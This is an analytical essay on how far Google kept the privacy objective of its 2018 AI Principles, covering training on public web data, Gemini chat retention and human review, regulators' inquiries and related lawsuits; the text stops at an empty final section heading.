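# Google's 2018 AI principle on privacy: what it promised and how far it was kept

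## What Google promised in 2018, what replaced it in 2025, and how to test it

Google's AI Principles are a public list of aims and limits for the company's own work on artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, published the first version on Google's blog on 7 June 2018. It set out seven objectives and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. The fifth objective was headed "Incorporate privacy design principles". On 4 February 2025, Google rewrote the document and replaced this objective with half a line.

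The list came out of a dispute over military work. Google had a contract on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to assess drone video, and reportedly agreed not to renew it after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Thirteen days before Pichai's post, the European Union had also begun to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. Pichai did not mention the GDPR, and it is hard to say how much it shaped the fifth objective.

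Pichai called the seven objectives "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but the line that introduces them is softer. Google said it would "assess AI applications in view of" the objectives, whereas it said it "will not design or deploy" AI in the four excluded areas. A day later, The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) described the whole list as having "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". Google used four verbs in the privacy objective, and examining each one helps show whether that criticism is fair to it.

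### Four verbs

Google first promised to "incorporate our privacy principles in the development and use of our AI technologies". This is the firmest of the four promises. It has no qualifier, and "development" covers training a model as well as the product that people later use. Its value depends on the privacy principles it refers to, which Pichai did not list.

Google (2010) first published five privacy principles in January 2010. It said it would use information to provide users with valuable products, build products that reflect strong privacy standards, make the collection of personal information transparent, give users "meaningful choices", and be a responsible steward of the information it holds. The same five were on its site in March 2016, in *Technologies and Principles*, where Google said it aims to be transparent about what it knows about individual users "where appropriate",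 an escape clause that therefore predates the AI Principles. A later list, *Our privacy and security principles*, adds promises never to sell personal information and to let people review, move or delete their data.

It is uncertain which list was current on 7 June 2018, but for most purposes it makes little difference. Both lists include openness about what Google collects and some choice for users, but neither includes a promise to ask for consent. Both are written mainly for people who use Google's products. Only the 2010 line on stewardship plainly covers everyone, including people whose words Google collected from the open web.

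Second, Google promised to "give opportunity for notice and consent". Notice means telling people what data an organisation collects about them and why, before or when it uses that data. Consent is a person's agreement to that use. An organisation can ask first (opt-in) or assume agreement until the person objects (opt-out), but only opt-in counts as consent under the GDPR. Google did not specify which it meant. It also promised only an "opportunity" for notice and consent, which a company could claim to have given with a settings page that few people ever open.

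Even so, the clause went further than European law in one respect. Consent is only one of the grounds on which an organisation may use personal data under the GDPR. Another, legitimate interests, sometimes lets an organisation use the data without offering people the chance to consent, once it has weighed its own interest against their rights.

The oddest of the four promises is to "encourage architectures with privacy safeguards", because Google designs its own systems and could have promised to use such architectures. The clause reflects privacy by design, which means building privacy protection into a system from the start. A developer might, for example, keep data on the user's phone or train a model with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result. Article 35 of the GDPR makes part of this idea a legal duty. It requires organisations to carry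 out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks and the measures against them, before they start processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Google promised nothing so definite in 2018. Under a literal reading, publishing a research paper or a free software library would count as encouragement.

Last, Google would "provide appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". "Provide" is firm, but "appropriate" takes much of the firmness back, since Google is the one who decides what is appropriate. There is some evidence of what the company had in mind. Three months later, Google's *Framework for Responsible Data Protection Regulation* (2018) set out what it thought the law should demand of every organisation:

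- an account of the types of personal information it collects, why it collects them, and how it uses or discloses them;
- a chance to object to processing "where feasible in the context of the service";
- access to the information that people have provided, with correction, deletion and download where practical.

Google added that control "does not require a specific consent or toggle for every use of data". This standard is modest, but it is fair to hold Google to it because the company wrote it at about the relevant time and for organisations in general.

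### From four clauses to half a line

A copy of Google's *AI Principles* from May 2024 still has the fifth objective as it was worded in 2018. A month later, Google's *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024), a working paper for policymakers, called the principles "seven clear commitments" and renamed the fifth "incorporate privacy by design". Google wrote that it used launch processes to ensure that "wherever appropriate" its generative AI products offered what it had promised in 2018, along with anonymisation and other protections. Teams of engineers, product specialists "and/or legal counsel" took "reasonable steps to assess relevant privacy risks" before a launch.

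The working paper did not change the official text of the principle, but it shows how Google had come to read it. "Wherever appropriate" now qualified every element, including notice and consent, whereas in 2018 the qualifier had applied only to transparency and control. The promise had also moved from the "development and use" of AI to generative AI products, which fits the paper's recommendation that privacy controls should mostly apply at the product stage and not to the public data used in training. Six years after its promise about consent, Google still left "the legal basis for data processing, sensitive data protections, and purpose limitations" for future discussion with regulators.

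The revision of 4 February 2025 went much further. Google's *Our AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Privacy appears in the last item under the second heading and once in the preamble.

| | June 2018 | June 2024 working paper | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy in general | "Incorporate privacy design principles" | "incorporate privacy by design" | "Promoting privacy and security"; in the preamble, "safeguarding user safety, security, and privacy" |
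| Google's own privacy principles | "incorporate" them in development and use | cited in a note | absent |
| Notice and consent | "give opportunity for" | "provide an opportunity for", wherever appropriate | absent |
| Architectures with safeguards | "encourage" | "encourage", wherever appropriate | absent |
| Transparency and control | "provide appropriate" | "include appropriate", wherever appropriate | absent |
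| Intellectual property | absent | absent from the principle | "respecting intellectual property rights" |

The 2025 principles drop every element of the 2018 privacy principle that an outsider could check against Google's conduct. They add intellectual property, which the 2018 objectives did not mention. Oddly, Google undertakes to *respect* intellectual property rights but only to *promote* privacy.

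This text was still in place in late 2026. ConductAtlas' *Promote privacy and security in AI*, an entry in a third-party archive of company terms, has the same clause in a capture of 24 September 2026, and Google wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the principles as updated in 2025 continue to guide its work. Google still uses the older language elsewhere. On its safety page, *Advancing AI safely and responsibly*, the company in November 2026 described "our privacy principles" as its guide in designing Circle to Search, a feature on Android phones, and told users that it puts them in control of their information. The complete 2018 objective also remained on Google's developer site for China in 2026, presumably by oversight. The shorter text therefore does not prove that Google's practice changed, but the AI Principles no longer contain a definite statement against which to measure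 that practice.

Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a post by the executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks to guide companies. They also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which they said democracies should lead. None of these reasons explains why Google dropped notice and consent. The second could support an argument that laws and shared standards now serve the purpose a company's own promise served in 2018, but Manyika and Hassabis did not make that argument for privacy, and it would be weak for people in countries without a law like the GDPR.

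The critics did not press them on the missing objective on notice, consent and control either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) to "vague language" that would let Google pursue AI for weapons and surveillance, and mentioned privacy only as one of the general risks of AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) about an "almost meaningless reference to human rights", with facial recognition in China and Russia as its main examples. Surveillance is a privacy matter, but neither group mentioned that the objective had disappeared, which is surprising for a privacy organisation like EPIC.

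### What could hold Google to its word

Google published its AI principles voluntarily, but it could still be liable for breaking them, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices and treats a broken privacy promise as one. In January 2024, FTC staff wrote that companies that host AI models for customers must keep their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", for example in promotional materials or terms of service. They also warned companies against omitting facts that matter to customers and against quietly changing privacy policies, and noted that the FTC had made firms delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. The next month, FTC officials said that a business "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments after collecting users’ data", as reported in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies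 About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024).

These statements are an enforcer's view, not court rulings. A deception case also needs a claim specific enough to be false. The 2018 words on notice and consent might support a case if Google had offered people neither. "Encourage" and "appropriate" are probably too vague, and it is hard to imagine a case based on "promoting privacy and security".

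Google, however, has been under an FTC privacy order since 2011. On 9 February 2010, thirteen days after publishing its five privacy principles, the company launched Google Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, and used Gmail users' names and contacts to populate it. In many cases this made private information public. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Google had falsely told people it would seek their consent before using their information for a new purpose. The FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) sets out the terms of the settlement. The Commission finalized it by a 4-0 vote and, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011), did not modify it.

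Part I of the order forbids Google to misrepresent the privacy of personal information, which the FTC defined to include names, contact lists, locations and IP addresses. This would seem to cover false statements in the AI Principles as well as in a privacy policy. Part III requires Google to run a documented privacy programme for new and existing products. Google must put named employees in charge, identify foreseeable risks, build controls against them and test those controls. Part IV requires an independent professional to certify the programme every two years. These requirements also apply to AI products, and they demand more than the 2018 principle's promise to "encourage architectures with privacy safeguards".

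Part II is probably the least useful provision for AI, though it looks like the most useful. It requires clear notice and "express affirmative consent" (opt-in), but only before Google shares an identified user's information *with a third party* in a way that contradicts its practices when it collected the information. When Google trains its own model on its own users' data, there is no third party. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, thought that even this requirement went too far. He wrote that Google had promised to ask for "consent" but had never specified that people would have to opt in, an ambiguity that returned in the AI Principles seven years later.

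The order runs for 20 years, until 2031 according to Privacy International's *FTC consent decree and Google's Buzz social media integration*. It is hard to judge from outside how closely the FTC enforces it. After a report that Google tracked people's location even when they had opted out, the agency told EPIC that the order was under review, according to EPIC's *In re Google Buzz*. The order may not last its full term. In June 2026, MLex (2026) listed it among the 20-year orders still in place, but also quoted the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as doubting that legitimate businesses need orders that long. Ferguson has staff reviewing the policy. Separately, the Trump administration told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to seek changes to orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency has already set aside one order, against Rytr, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside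 Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*.

### Three tests

Readers can ask whether Google kept its 2018 promise even if no one can enforce it. The 2018 text applies to conduct before 4 February 2025, including conduct that came to light later. The FTC officials' view implies that data collected under the old commitment also stays under it. For other conduct after that date, the same tests can show whether practice improved or got worse, but a failure is no longer a breach of the fifth objective.

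The first verb needs no test of its own, since what it imports is mostly transparency and choice.

| Clause | Kept | Partly kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and consent | Before using people's data for AI, Google told them what it would use and why, and asked for a yes or no | Notice came late, sat deep in a general policy or reached only some people; or Google assumed a yes and left people to opt out | People got no usable notice, or had no way to refuse |
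| Architectures with safeguards | Google assessed the risks before launch and built safeguards into the systems that most people use | Safeguards stayed in research or minor products, or arrived only after a leak or a complaint | Google launched without assessing the risks, or left out a workable safeguard for no good reason |
| Transparency and control | People could learn what data Google used and for what, and could object and delete, with settings that did what Google told them | The settings worked but covered only some uses, were hard to find, or cost people unrelated features | The settings did not do what Google told people, or there were none |

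Some of these criteria are debatable. Google could argue that an opt-out is an "opportunity" for consent, and the wording gives that some support, so an opt-out counts as partly kept rather than broken. The second test is stricter than the verb "encourage" because Google could hardly fail a literal test, and Pichai had promised standards that would govern product development, which publishing research does not do. The third test follows Google's own framework of September 2018, so it does not require a separate switch for every use of data.

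Decisions by regulators and courts are good evidence on all three, because officials can demand documents that outsiders never see. But officials rule on whether Google broke the law, which is different from whether it kept its promise. A regulator may fine Google for missing paperwork even though users had a real choice, or accept "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for using people's data even though Google never asked for their consent.

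## Notice and consent for people who are not using the product

Many of the people whose words or personal details helped train Google's chatbot, Gemini, have never used it. They posted in a forum, appeared in a news story or had a profile on an employer's website. Google launched Gemini as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it in February 2024.

In its June 2024 working paper, Google described how such pages reach a model. It gathers web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, then removes duplicates and low-quality material and filters the rest. In pre-training, the model picks up statistical patterns from the text by learning to predict the next word in a passage. Nobody has to work out whom a page is about, and Google called the processing "agnostic" about whether the data is personal. It is partly reassuring that Google isn't compiling a file on anyone, but this also means Google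 doesn't know whom to notify.

Google was fairly open about the data behind Bard's first model, LaMDA. Its researchers reported in *LaMDA* (2022) that they had used 1.56 trillion words, half of them dialogue from public forums and an eighth from C4, a cleaned-up copy of part of the web. In 2023 the Washington Post found copies of the Colorado and Florida voter registration databases among the hundred largest sites in C4, so a person could end up in the data by registering to vote. Google soon replaced LaMDA with PaLM 2 and then Gemini, and it has not published a similar breakdown for either.

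Google's main notice to the public was one sentence in its privacy policy. Google wrote that it used publicly available information to help train its "language models" and build features like Google Translate. On 1 July 2023, it changed "language models" to "AI models" and added Bard and its Cloud AI services to the examples. A spokesperson told The Verge that the change merely clarified that newer services were included, and that Google was building privacy safeguards into its AI in line with its AI Principles. So Google regarded the principles as covering this kind of training.

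The sentence in Google's privacy policy is clear enough, and the older version honestly described the general practice. But the policy didn't mention Bard until three months after its launch, and people without a Google account have little reason to read the policy.

Google took even longer to offer a way to refuse. In September 2023, after releasing PaLM 2 in May, it introduced Google-Extended, a setting that lets website owners tell Google not to use their pages to improve Bard. Only the site's owner can use the setting, so it isn't available to someone who posted on a forum in 2011 or was once named in a local newspaper.

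### Google's argument for using public data

Google made its fullest case in the same working paper, arguing that personal data makes up a "very small fraction" of training data but that models need it to get names right when they write about historical events. Google also argued that some information about people reduces bias and makes answers more accurate.

Google also argued that personal data is hard to filter out. Software often can't determine whether a word is a name, whether a person is alive or whether a passage is fiction. Filters also delete material that isn't personal. Google once considered filtering out a type of identifier but found that it had the same format as the four coordinates that describe a box. Deleting every number in that format could have made the model worse at geometry.

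The problem gets worse after training. Google wrote that tracing an answer to particular training data is difficult, and that removing the influence of chosen examples from a finished model is an "unsolved" research problem. Retraining the model without those examples would be possible in theory but very expensive.

Google preferred controls on products partly because products are where leaks and false statements about people reach someone. A developer can, for example, check whether a question concerns a private individual and decline to answer, or suppress an answer after approving a removal request. Google also warned that criminals and hostile intelligence services would train on public data regardless of the law, so restrictions would hold back only the companies that obey them. It therefore advised policymakers and regulators not to restrict the use of public data when they apply privacy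 law.

Much of this is a convincing argument against a legal duty to remove all personal data. The claim about the small fraction is weaker, because if only a thousandth of LaMDA's training text had been personal, that would still be more than 1.5 billion words. Google also conceded that filters make sense for some kinds of data, such as identity documents and payment card details.

The paper is much less convincing as a defence of Google's conduct under the 2018 principle. Google had promised to "give opportunity for notice and consent", and the difficulty of filtering has little bearing on that promise. No company could ask everyone named on the web for permission, but Google could have announced a training run in advance, explained which kinds of sites it would use and accepted objections from individuals. Matching objections to pages would have been laborious and imperfect, since many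 people share a name, but Google already handles requests from Europeans to remove results about them from Search. The difficulty of removing data from a finished model is, if anything, a reason to ask before training. The argument about criminals isn't relevant either, because Google's promise did not depend on what others would do.

The 2018 text did not limit the notice and consent clause to users, though Google could easily have done so. This weakens Google's better defence, which is that it never made this promise to people who don't use its products. The defence has some support, because Google's privacy principles were mostly about users and "notice and consent" usually describes a company's dealings with its customers.

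I would therefore count the clause as broken for this group.

Google did not ask any of these people for permission first, and most had no way to refuse. It gave website owners a way to opt out, but the option came late and covered only their own sites.

### What European law allows instead

Under the GDPR, Google can train on such data without consent if it can rely on legitimate interests. It must show that the processing is necessary and weigh its interest against people's rights, especially children's, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The law also normally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from another source, but the company can publish the information instead if informing them would take disproportionate effort. People can still object, but an objection made after training raises the problem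 of removal that Google described.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion accepting that legitimate interests can justify training AI models, judged case by case. The balance between those interests and people's rights depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, and the Board wrote that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the privacy policy sentence Google changed in July 2023. The Board also listed measures that could tip the balance in a company's favour, such as leaving out certain websites and letting people object before training.

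In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data. This would strengthen Google's legal position.

### Bard's delay and the PaLM 2 inquiry

In June 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Google's lead privacy regulator in the EU, said Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU that week without first giving the DPC a detailed briefing or an impact assessment. Google postponed the launch until 13 July. By then, according to the DPC, Google had improved transparency and user controls, and it agreed to report back after three months. The regulator was able to get Google to make changes quickly, but these changes did little for people who didn't use Bard but whose information was in its training data.

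On 12 September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into PaLM 2, a model that Google had said would power more than 25 products and features, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC probes Google's AI model over personal data collection*. The DPC is examining whether Google was required to carry out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2 and, if so, whether it did. The inquiry is narrow, because Google could have written an excellent assessment without notifying anyone, and the DPC could find a breach without deciding whether the training itself was lawful. Google had also already moved on to Gemini (Fortune, 2024).

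The inquiry has made little visible progress. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list it among the ten final decisions or the large cross-border inquiries that reached a key stage that year. It was probably one of the 53 cross-border inquiries still open at the end of 2025, and the Commission does not seem to have announced a decision since. The report does include a broader inquiry, begun seven months later, into X's use of public posts to train its Grok models. That inquiry covers the lawfulness of the training and what X told people.

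The DPC fined Google €403 million over location data in September 2026, in an inquiry that began in 2020, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). At that pace, it would not reach a decision on PaLM 2 until 2030 or later.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has achieved more for the people whose data is at stake through informal talks with other companies. According to the DPC, Meta paused its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024 at the regulator's request. Before going ahead, Meta notified all users, gave them more time and made its objection form easier to use. LinkedIn reduced the amount of data it planned to use and explained more clearly how members could opt out. The DPC stressed that it had not approved either company's training. Meta and LinkedIn could contact people more easily than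 Google could, because they were training on their own members' posts. Still, they gave people notice and a chance to object before training, which Google does not seem to have offered the people in PaLM 2's web data.

### A privacy suit that became a copyright suit

In the United States, the main challenge began as a privacy case. On 11 July 2023, ten days after Google changed its policy, eight people identified only by their initials sued Google in California. They alleged that it had taken their online posts, including those on social media and Google's own platforms, to train Bard. Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet* lists copyright infringement "and other torts" among the claims, and those torts included invasion of privacy and negligence. Google responded that "using publicly available information to learn is not stealing" and is not an invasion of privacy.

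No court seems to have decided whether Google was right about privacy. In June 2024 the judge dismissed an amended complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, and their next version covered only copyright. They may have dropped the privacy claims for tactical reasons. American privacy claims usually depend on a reasonable expectation of privacy, which is hard to show for a public post, whereas the owner of a registered copyright can seek fixed damages without proving a financial loss.

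The case then merged with one by visual artists to become *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, and the plaintiffs filed a joint *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* in December 2024. They now seek compensation for authors and artists "whose registered copyrighted works" Google used, according to *In Re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a page by BFA, one of their law firms. Someone whose home address or illness appears on a web page has no such work to register, so would not be covered.

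Even the narrower case has moved slowly:

- In April 2025, the court struck out the proposed class as "fail-safe", according to Law360's *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. In a fail-safe class, people count as members only if they would win. The plaintiffs were allowed to redefine it.
- In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the claims about ten AI models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to them, as well as all claims against Google's parent, Alphabet. Gemini was not among the ten, and some infringement claims went ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).
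- In February 2026, Lee paused the exchange of evidence until she had decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. She heard arguments on that question the next day.
- In September 2026, seven textbook authors asked to join and lead a group of their own. Google and the existing plaintiffs' lawyers both objected, and the court set a hearing for 6 January 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026). Lee had not ruled on the class by then, and there was no sign of a ruling in early December.

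At the February hearing, Google argued that it had acquired the books and images legitimately, according to Miller's *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* (2026). It also insisted that it needs no individual permission for content that people upload to its services, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026). Google holds broad licences to such content, and Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) described them as a possible obstacle to a class action. A licence may well settle the copyright question for the person who uploaded a video, but it is a poor substitute for consent from the other people in the video, who did not agree to the licence.

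In July 2026, publishers brought another copyright class action, alleging that Google trained Gemini without permission on works supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar. No court had ruled on the allegation when Southern (2026) reported on the case in *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*.

### Voices and faces

Other plaintiffs have sued over more obviously personal data. David Greene, a former host at the American radio network NPR, alleged in January 2026 that Google had imitated his voice without his consent for the male podcast host in NotebookLM, a research tool that can turn documents into audio discussions. Google called the claim baseless and said it had hired and paid a professional actor for the voice.

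Google also faces allegations over faces that its Nest home cameras scan. Nest's familiar face detection learns to recognise people who come to the door. The camera's owner switches it on, and visitors and couriers can't see or change its settings. Google tells owners that, depending on local law, they may need consent from the people they identify. Leaving this to owners may be practical, but it means visitors can consent only if the owner asks them. The allegations are unproven, and scanning a face to recognise a visitor is different from using it to train a general model.

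### What Google has to disclose about its training data

New laws require some of the openness that Google left to its own discretion in 2018. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. But the requirement uses the state privacy law's definition of personal information, which excludes much publicly available information. A developer may therefore be able to answer "no" even if it has trained on web pages full of names.

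The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary. Under the official template, large developers should list the most heavily used web domains, so people could at least check whether a forum they once used is among them. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

In the model card it voluntarily published for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google listed public web documents, data from its crawlers, licensed material, user data and synthetic data among the model's sources. It did not estimate how much of this was personal or name the websites, so people can't tell from the card whether Gemini learned from their old forum posts.

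## Notice, choice and control for users of Google's own products

Google can show users of its products a notice before they type anything, give them a privacy setting and save their choice. It could not easily do this for strangers on the web. The Gemini app is a good test of how Google used this advantage, because people type things into it that they would not post in public.

### One health question

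Suppose an adult with a personal Google account asks the Gemini app whether ibuprofen is safe to take with an antidepressant, a question that suggests a diagnosis.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which supplements the general privacy policy, sets the rules for such a chat. In it, Google warns users not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn’t want a reviewer to see" or Google to use to improve its services. The warning is frank, and anyone who took it literally would not ask the question. But it is in a long document, and Google also offers Gemini as a "personal AI assistant" that can read a user's email and photos, which does little to encourage users to hold back.

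What Google does with a question someone asks Gemini depends mostly on a setting called Keep activity, which is on by default for adults. While it is on, Google saves the chat to the person's account and may use it to train generative AI models. Human reviewers, including employees of outside contractors, also read some of the chats. They judge whether Gemini's answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve its models.

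Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to a contractor. This doesn't make the chat anonymous, because Google may keep the person's language, device type and location information with it, and people often put names or other identifying details in their questions.

One question can therefore exist in several copies, and deleting the chat removes only some of them:

| What Google holds | How long | If the person deletes the chat |
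|---|---|---|
| The chat saved in the account | 18 months by default; the person can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Google deletes it |
| A copy that a human reviewer has read | Up to three years | It remains |
| Reviewed feedback and the chats sent with it | Up to three years | It remains |
| A temporary chat, or any chat while Keep activity is off | 72 hours, unless the person sends feedback | It would expire anyway |
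| Information that Gemini passed to another Google service | As long as that service's policy allows | It remains |

So users cannot delete the copy of a chat that a human reviewer has read. Google says this is because it no longer connects reviewed chats to an account. It could presumably keep a key linking the two to honour deletions, but this would weaken the separation that protects users from reviewers. A retention limit shorter than three years would avoid that trade-off. Deletion doesn't undo training either, since Google described removing chosen examples from a finished model as an unsolved problem.

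If the person asks the question aloud, Google also saves the recording, but doesn't use it to improve its services unless the person gives permission. The transcript follows the ordinary rules, so Google can use it without that permission.

Gemini may also use the question to personalise later answers if the person has turned on its Memory feature. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell people clearly if that changes. By contrast, Google clarified in October 2026 that it could personalise ads with information people share through Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that connects services such as Gmail and Photos to Search, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026). Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* has a similar explanation. Someone who connects these services to get better search results may not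 expect better-targeted ads as well.

### What the off switch does

People can stop Google from training on their future chats by turning off Keep activity or starting a temporary chat. This is a real choice, though it has drawbacks. For the health question, a temporary chat is probably the best option.

The Keep activity setting controls both the user's chat history and Google's training, so users can't save their typed chats without also letting Google train on them. Google separates the two for audio, which suggests that it could do so for text. Turning the setting off also disconnects Gmail and other Workspace apps from Gemini and disables the feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser. Some of these functions may need a saved record to work, but none of them seems to need Google to be able to train on the user's chats.

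The switch also does less than it used to. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2024), Google told users that turning the setting off would keep their future conversations from human review. By October 2026, human reviewers could still read chats to help protect Google, its users and the public, even when the setting was off or the chat was temporary. Google also now tells users that it can turn their chats into anonymised data to improve its services even when the setting is off. Users can choose much the same retention periods as in 2024, when Google kept chats for 18 months by default and users could change that to 3 or 36.

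There is a good case for some safety review, since people can use a chatbot to plan serious harm. But someone who turned the setting off in 2024 to keep strangers from reading their chats would have to reread the notice to learn that turning it off no longer fully prevents this. Google has also narrowed its promise about accounts. In 2024, it told users that the conversations reviewers saw were not associated with any account. It now promises only to disconnect chats from accounts before sending them to service providers.

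Keeping up with the notice takes some effort. Between late March and early October 2026, ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline*, an automated archive, recorded 11 changes that it rated as material. Many described new features, so Google was at least keeping the notice up to date.

Google doesn't really argue that it got consent to use typed chats to improve its models. Under European law, it relies on legitimate interests for this use, and on consent for Memory, the Voice Match feature and the use of recordings. It also relied on legitimate interests for typed chats in 2024, when the 2018 promise still applied. It is unclear how relying on legitimate interests fits with the GDPR's stricter rules for health data, which normally require explicit consent or another specific exception.

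Gemini's typed chats therefore meet the middle standard on both tests that concern users. Google told people what it did and let them opt out, but it assumed consent, put the details in a long notice and removed other functions for people who opted out. Of the later changes, temporary chats were an improvement, but the weaker off switch made things worse.

### Business customers and other chatbots

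By contrast, Google promises business customers who use Workspace, its paid package of email, documents and other office software, that it will not use their content to train generative models outside their own organisation without permission, and that it will not have people review it. Google says administrators can choose how long to keep conversations, for example three months, 18 months or three years. If they turn history off, Google still keeps new chats for up to 72 hours.

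The default for businesses weakens any argument that Google has to train on chats to offer Gemini. Businesses have lawyers and bargaining power, and many would refuse to put client files into a product that used them for training. Consumers can't negotiate, and paying doesn't necessarily help them, because the consumer notice also covers people with a paid Google AI plan. Business terms don't necessarily give individual employees a choice either, since the administrator sets the rules.

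Google's consumer default is common in the industry. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to use customers' chats for training by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information. The study is sounder than most rankings of chatbots because it applied the same questions, based mainly on California privacy law, to every company. But it covered only what companies disclosed, so it could not show whether they followed their own policies. Competitors' standard practice is also a poor defence for Google, which had promised more than that.

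### People listening to Google Assistant

In July 2019, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported that contractors were listening to recordings from Google Assistant, the voice assistant on Google's phones and speakers. Its journalists heard more than a thousand recordings. The Assistant had made 153 of them without anyone clearly saying the phrase that activates it, and some of these captured private conversations.

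Google replied that its language experts reviewed only about 0.2 per cent of recordings and that these were not linked to user accounts. This probably did not reassure people who had said their address aloud. Google had told users that it kept recordings to improve its services, but few would have understood from this that a person might listen to them.

In August 2019 Hamburg's data protection regulator opened proceedings to stop the reviews for three months, and Google agreed to suspend them across the EU. The next month, Google apologised for not making its use of the data easier to understand. It said that it did not keep Assistant recordings by default and would resume human review only for people who had confirmed that they wanted to take part.

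Google clearly failed to give notice here, 13 months after it published the 2018 principle, and then properly remedied the failure. It moved from a general statement to opt-in, the highest standard in the consent test, but only after a leak and pressure from a regulator. The opt-in rule for Gemini recordings follows the same approach. However, Google now saves Gemini audio with a person's activity by default, and if Gemini activates by accident and responds, Google treats the audio like any other request.

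American users had also sued in 2019, alleging that the Assistant recorded them without being activated and that Google used the recordings for advertising. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle the case but denied wrongdoing, so the settlement is weak evidence about what it did with the recordings.

### Gemini in Gmail

The main dispute about consent to Gemini itself is *Thele v. Google*, filed in federal court in California in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Google used to ask people before turning on Gemini in its email, messaging and video-call services (Gmail, Chat and Meet), but then turned it on for everyone who did not object. Thomas Thele alleges that he neither turned on the setting nor received notice of the change, according to the National Law Review. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose communications Gemini tracked in this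 way.

Google denied wrongdoing, telling The Verge in November 2025 that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. In its January 2026 motion to dismiss *Thele v. Google LLC*, it argued more narrowly that the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered harm, according to Law360.

The denial about training matters because a tool that reads an email to summarise it for its owner is less intrusive than a model that learns from it. But the denial does not cover cases where a person connects Gmail to the separate Gemini app and asks about an email. Google then allows itself to save information from Gmail and use it to improve Gemini Apps.

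Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. She wrote that the plaintiffs had not alleged "that their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking", according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, and the complaint described what Gemini could have read but did not identify anything it did read. Vivian Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, noted that the judge also refused to consider an order against future tracking, because the plaintiffs could remove that risk themselves by turning the feature off.

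The judge did not decide whether Google had told users about the change or whether they had consented. An off switch can prevent future harm, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to the earlier use. The ruling also exposes a practical problem, because users usually can't see what an AI system has read in their accounts. Google has the records, but the plaintiffs would normally get access to them only if the case survives a motion to dismiss.

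Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file an amended complaint. They have since filed one, accusing Google of turning the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in, according to MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). The court seems not to have ruled on it by early December.

If the allegation is true, Google stopped asking users for consent first and began assuming they had consented, without giving them usable notice. The alleged change came after February 2025, so it would not usually count as a breach of the fifth objective. The emails are harder to judge, because many date from the years when the promise was in force and, in the FTC officials' view, would still be covered by it.

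### Gemini in schools

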